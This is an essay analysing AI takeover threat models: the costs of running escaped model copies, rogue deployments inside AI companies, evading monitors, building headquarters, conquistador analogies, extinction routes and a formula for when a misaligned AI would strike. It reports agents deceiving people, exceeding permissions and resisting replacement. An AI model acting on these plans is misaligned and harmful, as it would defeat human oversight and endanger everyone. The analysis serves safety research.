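The copies might earn more through crime. In a November 2024 threat model of what it called rogue replication, METR estimated that taking over 5% of one type of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to a population of escaped copies growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. METR also expected the authorities to struggle to shut down copies spread across many hidden sites.

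At $1 an hour per copy, $300 million a year from fraud would keep about 34,000 copies running. Ten million copies would cost about $88 billion a year, so they would need to make most of their money some other way or steal the computing power.

The first copy might be the hardest to pay for. In a rough calculation from the online debate, a leading model's weights take up 10 terabytes. Just holding them would take about 20 servers, each with eight H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, running even one copy would cost $320 an hour, or about $2.8 million a year. But the same servers might produce 15,000 tokens a second, enough for 300 copies at 50 tokens a second each. If 300 copies shared the cost, each would have to earn only a little over $1 an hour.

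An escaped copy of such a model would need stolen computing power or a rich backer at the outset, so it could not start small and grow gradually. It could then add hundreds of copies at almost no extra cost. It would also need its own weights, and Wiblin reports that two people have to approve access to these at Anthropic and OpenAI. None of this protects against a smaller model whose weights are already public, if one ever reached human level.

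### Would escaped copies fall behind?

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much the outside route matters. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that it gets too little attention and called for a nonproliferation treaty. "Adaptation" here means the copies change in response to attempts to remove them. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, but thought people might never get rid of the last ones, because an AI that survives in one place can spread again. He put the chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60% if an AI could adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. He did not expect the first such AIs to kill everyone.

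Segerie argues in part that natural selection would make the population harder to remove over time, because copies that are better at surviving leave more copies. Selection requires differences that copies can pass on. Identical weights provide none, but copies could pass on different notes or instructions, or train their weights further. Suppose each copy makes an average of one new copy a week, and people shut down copies at a rate of 0.9 per existing copy per week. At first, one copy in 100 has instructions that halve its shutdown rate, and it passes them on. Copies with those instructions would be in the majority after about ten weeks.

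Selection could also change what the copies want. Those that put more effort into spreading would become more common, even if the original AI had no wish to spread. But this could happen only after the population had become able to survive.

Sceptics reply that escaped copies would be operating on the fringes of society, evading constant efforts to find them, while AI companies kept improving their own models with far more chips. To stay competitive, the escaped copies would have to improve just as fast. A growing population of copies would also have to fool the police and everyone it did business with. The sceptics accept that a superintelligence could do all this, but they doubt that human-level AIs could. Some add that researchers first proposed measuring replication because it was easy to measure and would roughly track other dangers, and that people later mistook it for the main danger.

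Others have pointed out that the copies could steal newer models instead of doing their own research to keep up. This is possible, but the outside route would then depend on repeatedly breaking into the companies with the strongest reasons to stop it. A more modest version of Segerie's concern seems right. The world could probably keep escaped AIs from getting most of its chips, and their position would get worse as suppliers became more careful, but shutting down every copy could still be very difficult. An AI that survived would be a lasting nuisance, and it might become more dangerous if AI companies slowed down and it did not.

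METR gave rogue replication lower priority after its 2024 analysis, and its 2026 assessment is about agents inside AI companies. This priority makes sense for human-level systems, because a few escaped copies would struggle to pay for servers while companies ran far more copies of models that might be just as misaligned, and gave them sensitive work.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

The July 2026 incident made people take the outside route more seriously. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would grow if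 AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

Amodei gave two reasons for concern. One was the incident itself, and he said similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at his own company. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But he did not calculate how many computers such a swarm could hijack or how long it could keep them. His warning is part of the essay's argument for slowing down AI development. His deadline falls between March and September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

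John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Tests have supplied some of that evidence, although on easy targets. His better objection is that the strongest models need huge data centres, and that the world has very little computing infrastructure that could host them.

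This is a good reason to doubt that millions of copies will soon be running across the internet, but a botnet would not need that many. A hijacked computer can do harm with a small program that takes orders from elsewhere, so a few copies in one data centre might control millions of machines. Zhou and Freeman's estimate for hijacked TV boxes suggests those machines would add very little to the number of copies. Amodei's warning is therefore mainly about how much damage a swarm could do, and only indirectly about how it could grow.

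A botnet could still help the copies multiply if they used it to make money or get into better computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware. Its developer could not then turn it off. The cloud company could, but only if it realised that its customer was an AI. Aguirre thinks the AI could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money.

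People defending against such a swarm would share weaknesses too. In 2024, a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Ortutay also notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to fix their software. But these organisations have few of the chips that a leading model needs, so a swarm could not run many more copies of itself in most of the places that are easiest to attack.

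### Growing inside an AI company

Cotra thinks a takeover could start inside an AI company, which already has the weights, the chips and a commercial reason to run more copies. Agents would first set up a hidden rogue deployment on the company's own computers, then weaken the systems meant to find it. The company, unaware, would keep buying chips and training more capable models. The agents would recruit these models and try to give them the group's aims, and the new models would protect and extend the deployment. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of the company and all its later models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models, which could give the group a chance to seize power.

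On this path, the copies would not need to earn money or find chips, because the company would pay for the computing. Suppose ten copies secretly shaped the goals of the next model, and the company then ran 300,000 copies of it. The group would have grown by the equivalent of about 15 doublings, and people would have started every new copy.

But developers can't yet shape a model's goals reliably, even with full control of the training, and the agents would have to shape their successor's goals in secret. If they failed, the company would have a more capable model that did not share their aims and might expose them. Cotra's path also assumes that the agents have goals that extend beyond their current task.

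In late August 2026, Cotra predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months. The forecast covers only the first step, not a takeover.

The best evidence on that step comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

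The foothold Rein identified at Anthropic seems to have been small. Wiblin says it would have been enough for roughly one copy of a leading model. Rein thought that a deeply misaligned Claude trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most, and that the company could then undo most of what it had done.

The agents were weakest at the skills they would need to last longer. METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. An agent can't learn these skills by trial and error, because its first failure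 may expose it.

The agents also had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and monitors can read what they write. When Rein played a misaligned AI, he got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. This protection would disappear if future models could do the same reasoning without writing it down.

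METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Wiblin thinks an agent that started a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would mainly do so to get more computing power for its task. An agent with that motive would have no reason to keep the deployment going after the task was over, let alone to recruit the next generation of models.

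METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left the project without the public knowing, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR says that these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, but also that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final text. The date is a more serious limitation. METR assessed the agents that the companies were using between 16 February and 16 March, and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

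By July, agents at OpenAI were keeping an unauthorised project going for days, but the company's usual monitoring was off and the agents made little effort to hide from people. Cotra's path would require a deployment to stay hidden from people who were looking for it, probably for months, until the company trained another model. If the company had a 10% chance of finding the deployment each week, the deployment would have about a 6% chance of lasting six months. At 2% a week, it would have a 59% chance. Rein's estimate for early 2026, of days or weeks, implies a weekly chance of discovery well above 10%.

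## Whether a small group could overpower everyone else

A few hundred copies of a human-level AI might survive in hiding and still be far from ruling the world. They would have no soldiers or land, and their computers would depend on people for power and repairs. To take over, they would need physical force or a way to stop people from using it. They would also need humans to act for them, at least until robots could do the work, and computers to run on that nobody could switch off.

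### Karnofsky's AI headquarters

In an appendix to his 2022 essay, Karnofsky describes how AIs might get all of this. He imagines AIs that work throughout the economy and mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Most of their servers are in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if they realised what was happening. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can run servers, do research and build robots and weapons.

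AIs could recruit people to help them get a headquarters, through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment once AIs are in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only property held by humans. The AIs could also take over a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could eventually become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

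A few copies of an AI model might manage the early steps. About 20 servers could run 300 copies of a leading model, and they would fit in one large room that a human ally could rent. But the later steps rely on AIs all over the world joining in, so that people can't get much use out of their own servers and robots. Without that help, the 300 copies would have to defend the room against the police.

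Karnofsky's replies to common objections also get weaker when the AIs are few. He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could recruit people and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Such a population would be alarming mainly because of its size. Three hundred such people would be more like a criminal gang whose members can never leave the house, and anyone they hired to help could go to the police.

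Hijacked machines might suit a small group better, because one break-in could capture many of them. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving hostile AIs bodies. But the group could do this only after people have bought millions of capable robots and connected them to the internet.

Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments doesn't protect humanity if the AIs side with each other, although some people expect it to create a protective balance of power. In his view, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. By that measure, a small group of AIs would lose badly, because it would face billions of people and every AI that still did what people asked.

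Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In revolutions, people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A reader of the essay replied that humans would do the same, and would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war, because almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover. The comparison with revolutions also assumes a large population ready to rise up. A small group would first have to spend months or years recruiting and building, which would give people more time to notice.

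### Three conquests by small forces

Karnofsky's measure may be the wrong one, since small forces have sometimes conquered much larger ones. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives three examples from the early 1500s in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a response to the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
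|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| What he took | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Time needed | About two years to take the capital | A few months to take the emperor's place, decades for full control | About seven years |
| Epidemic | Broke out during the war | Already under way | None that helped him |
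| Divisions he used | Peoples who resented Aztec rule | A civil war | Local conflicts |

Cortés had 13 horses and a few cannons. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Kokotajlo reports, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the winning side. It is more remarkable that they ended up in charge of their own allies, whom they later betrayed, than that a tiny army beat a huge one.

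Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. He doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He also credits the Europeans' cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for over a century, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

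Applied to AI, this suggests a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with the advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

Readers objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease. One cited Charles Mann's history *1493* for the claim that epidemics had weakened the Aztecs before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo read the book and found that it mostly said otherwise. Smallpox broke out after the Spaniards had killed the emperor and fled the capital, and it struck Cortés's allies too. That is a fair answer for Mexico, although the epidemic still caused a lot of chaos that Cortés could exploit. It doesn't work for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo also replied that disease didn't help Afonso, but Afonso had the most modest goal of the three, since he took ports and never tried to conquer a whole empire.

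Another reader drew on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to point out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and looked for allies themselves. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of Cortés's warriors, wanted the Aztecs gone for their own reasons. The Spaniards then left most local rulers in place and worked through them, and took a very long time to establish more direct control. On this view, the Spaniards joined a local war and gradually came to dominate the side that won.

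Kokotajlo also went looking for successes when he chose his examples. When asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas and found little, and that their members had died of starvation or something similar. He says the same nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He argues that three such conquests from one small region within 30 years can't be a coincidence, and I think he's right. That shows Europeans of the time had some general advantage, but the question for AI is whether a small group would have a similar one.

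A small group of AI systems would have some of the same advantages as the conquistadors. Its opponents would be divided, and it could offer a government or company valuable help against a rival. Few people would have experience negotiating with an AI that meant to betray them. Copies with shared goals might also quarrel less than the conquistadors, who fought a civil war among themselves in Peru.

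But escaped copies of a human-level AI could not fight from the first day, as Cortés could. They would also have no homeland to send a second expedition, whereas Cortés had Europe behind him. *Cortés, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* argues that the Aztecs could have beaten him but had no realistic chance in the long run against a determined European campaign. The copies would also depend on their opponents for electricity and spare parts. And the Aztecs had never heard of Spain, while people have been telling stories about AI takeover for decades.

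### Where would the army come from?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, draws a different lesson from the European conquests. He says the Europeans were no smarter than the people they met. They won because they brought cannons and muskets (and diseases), and without any tools it would have taken them decades to make a gun. Lee argues that intelligence can't replace an industrial base, which an AI would not have at the start.

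Lee tests Karnofsky's claim that AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He supposes an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Workers building killer robots would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building the factory on a remote Pacific island would first require a port and an airport, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles, but a global war would require heavier equipment. Lee concludes that any such group would "get noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

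I find this convincing about building an army from scratch, especially for a few hundred copies with a few million dollars, but less convincing about taking over an army that already exists. Someone planning a coup tries to take command of existing tanks rather than build new ones. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a few people could use AI's skills in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to seize power. It also describes how AI systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to later generations of models, until armed forces were using disloyal ones. A small group of misaligned copies could try the same thing on its own behalf, much as Cotra imagines, and it wouldn't need to build any factories.

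Lee proposes that people avoid putting AI in control of weapons and important infrastructure, though he accepts that they may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

### Could AI kill everyone?

An AI group without an army might turn to weapons that don't need one. In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which its lead scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count catastrophes with survivors.

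They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too spread out, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Engineered pathogens.** They could not rule this out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
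- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called it a true extinction threat but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, for example by releasing a pathogen and then using nuclear weapons on the survivors.

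On every route, the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Human-level copies in a rented server room would clearly lack the last, because the people they killed would include those who keep the power on.

The study is useful because it works through quantities, but it covers only three routes, and its assessment of pathogens may already be too reassuring. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. If this is right, an AI could more easily guide a human helper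 through the work.

Extinction is also a different outcome from takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control could kill everyone later if it wanted to, by any method and without hurrying.

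This is a good criticism of using the study to dismiss takeover. An AI that ruled living people could do without two of the four requirements, because it would not need the objective of extinction and could make people maintain its computers. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could have bombed another city the next day. A few AI copies might manage one terrible attack without being able to occupy anything afterwards. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. A lasting takeover would require every major power to give in or collapse.

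### Would people unite in time?

People fighting a small group of AIs would have AI systems of their own, probably far more. If a company ran 300,000 copies and 300 had escaped, the defenders would outnumber the attackers by a thousand to one. Numbers matter less in hacking, because defenders have to fix every weakness and an attacker needs only one. If the defenders' AIs secured 99% of 10,000 vulnerable organisations, the attackers could still get into the other 100 and do a lot of harm. But to take over, they would need to capture particular targets, such as armies and power grids, and hold them while the defenders tried to retake them.

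RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to explore how a government might respond. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. The two-hour exercise begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

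The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to ready forces around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down infected machines, and they had no plan for doing so.

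So humanity could unite against a common enemy only if people knew who the enemy was. A small group of AIs could gain a lot from a week of confusion, especially if two nuclear powers spent it threatening each other. But the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, because its designers assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, which is the hard part for a small group.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) makes the same assumption throughout and considers three last resorts. One is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Another is to shut down the internet, but it has too many redundant connections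 for this to work fully, and people need it for essential services. The last is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but nobody knows whether that would work, and people might lose control of the specialised AI too. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable.

He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Those measures would work against a few hundred copies in one or two places. People would therefore have a large advantage if they found the group early, and a much smaller one if it had already spread. Preparation would help in either case. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that defences able to stop an AI from doing harm would protect people even if a criminal or a hostile state had sent it.

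### When would an AI try?

An AI that wanted to take over would also have to decide when. Suppose it has a chance p1 of winning if it tries now. If it waits, it has a chance s of surviving with its goals unaltered, and after that a chance p2 of winning. If victory is worth as much later as now, and a failed attempt is no worse for the AI than retraining, it does better to wait when

s × p2 > p1.

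This covers only the choice between trying now and trying later. An AI with modest goals might do better never to try. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance now (p1) | Chance later (p2) | Chance of surviving unaltered (s) | Value of waiting (s × p2) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI that expects to stay in use | 1% | 30% | 50% | 15% | Wait |
| Weak AI whose developers will soon replace it | 1% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | Try now |
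| Weak AI with a stronger rival | 1% | 3% | 30% | 0.9% | Try now |
| Strong AI that expects to stay in use | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% | Try now |

The weak AI in the first row has a lot to gain by waiting, because more chips will exist later, people may hand over more control, and armies may buy more robots. It should wait unless its chance of surviving unaltered is below about 3% (1/30). The strong AI faces the same risk of retraining but has less room to improve, so it acts.

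The same reasoning works month by month. If an AI's chance of winning doubles every three months, it rises by about 26% a month, and the AI should keep waiting as long as it has at least a 79% chance of getting through each month unaltered. If its chance of winning rises by only 5% a month, the threshold is about 95%. A patient AI would therefore tend to strike when its position stopped improving quickly, or when it expected people to interfere.

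The threat of replacement is plausible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a model could reasonably expect a successor within months. But it could also look for ways to survive longer. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a model that decides it is too risky to design its own successor, and suggests that fleeing might then be the rational choice. Fleeing would raise s in the formula without the AI having to win a conflict yet. An AI that can recognize a hopeless war is therefore more likely to try to escape than to start one.

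Rivals can also force a group to attempt a takeover early. *Cortés, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* suggests that Cortés attacked before he could be confident of winning because he wanted to conquer the Aztecs before other Europeans could. A group of AIs that expected another group to seize power might likewise strike too soon, and humans might defeat it.

A failed takeover attempt would be a valuable warning. Suppose ten AIs each make an attempt in turn, with a 1% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is almost 10%. If the first failure frightens people into taking precautions that cut the chance for each later attempt to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2%, and just over half of that comes from the first attempt. So replacing models often could make people safer, though uncomfortably, by pushing misaligned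 models to act while they were still weak.

But the warning helps only if people recognise it and respond. OpenAI's staff saw agents using unauthorised message boards in May and June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead in July. An AI would also have to misjudge its chances or feel cornered to make a hopeless attempt. METR found in early 2026 that agents were poor at predicting what an opponent would do, so misjudgement is quite likely for now. The weak AI in the first row would attack at once if it believed its 1% chance was 20%, but if it knew its real chances, it would keep working normally and people would get no warning.
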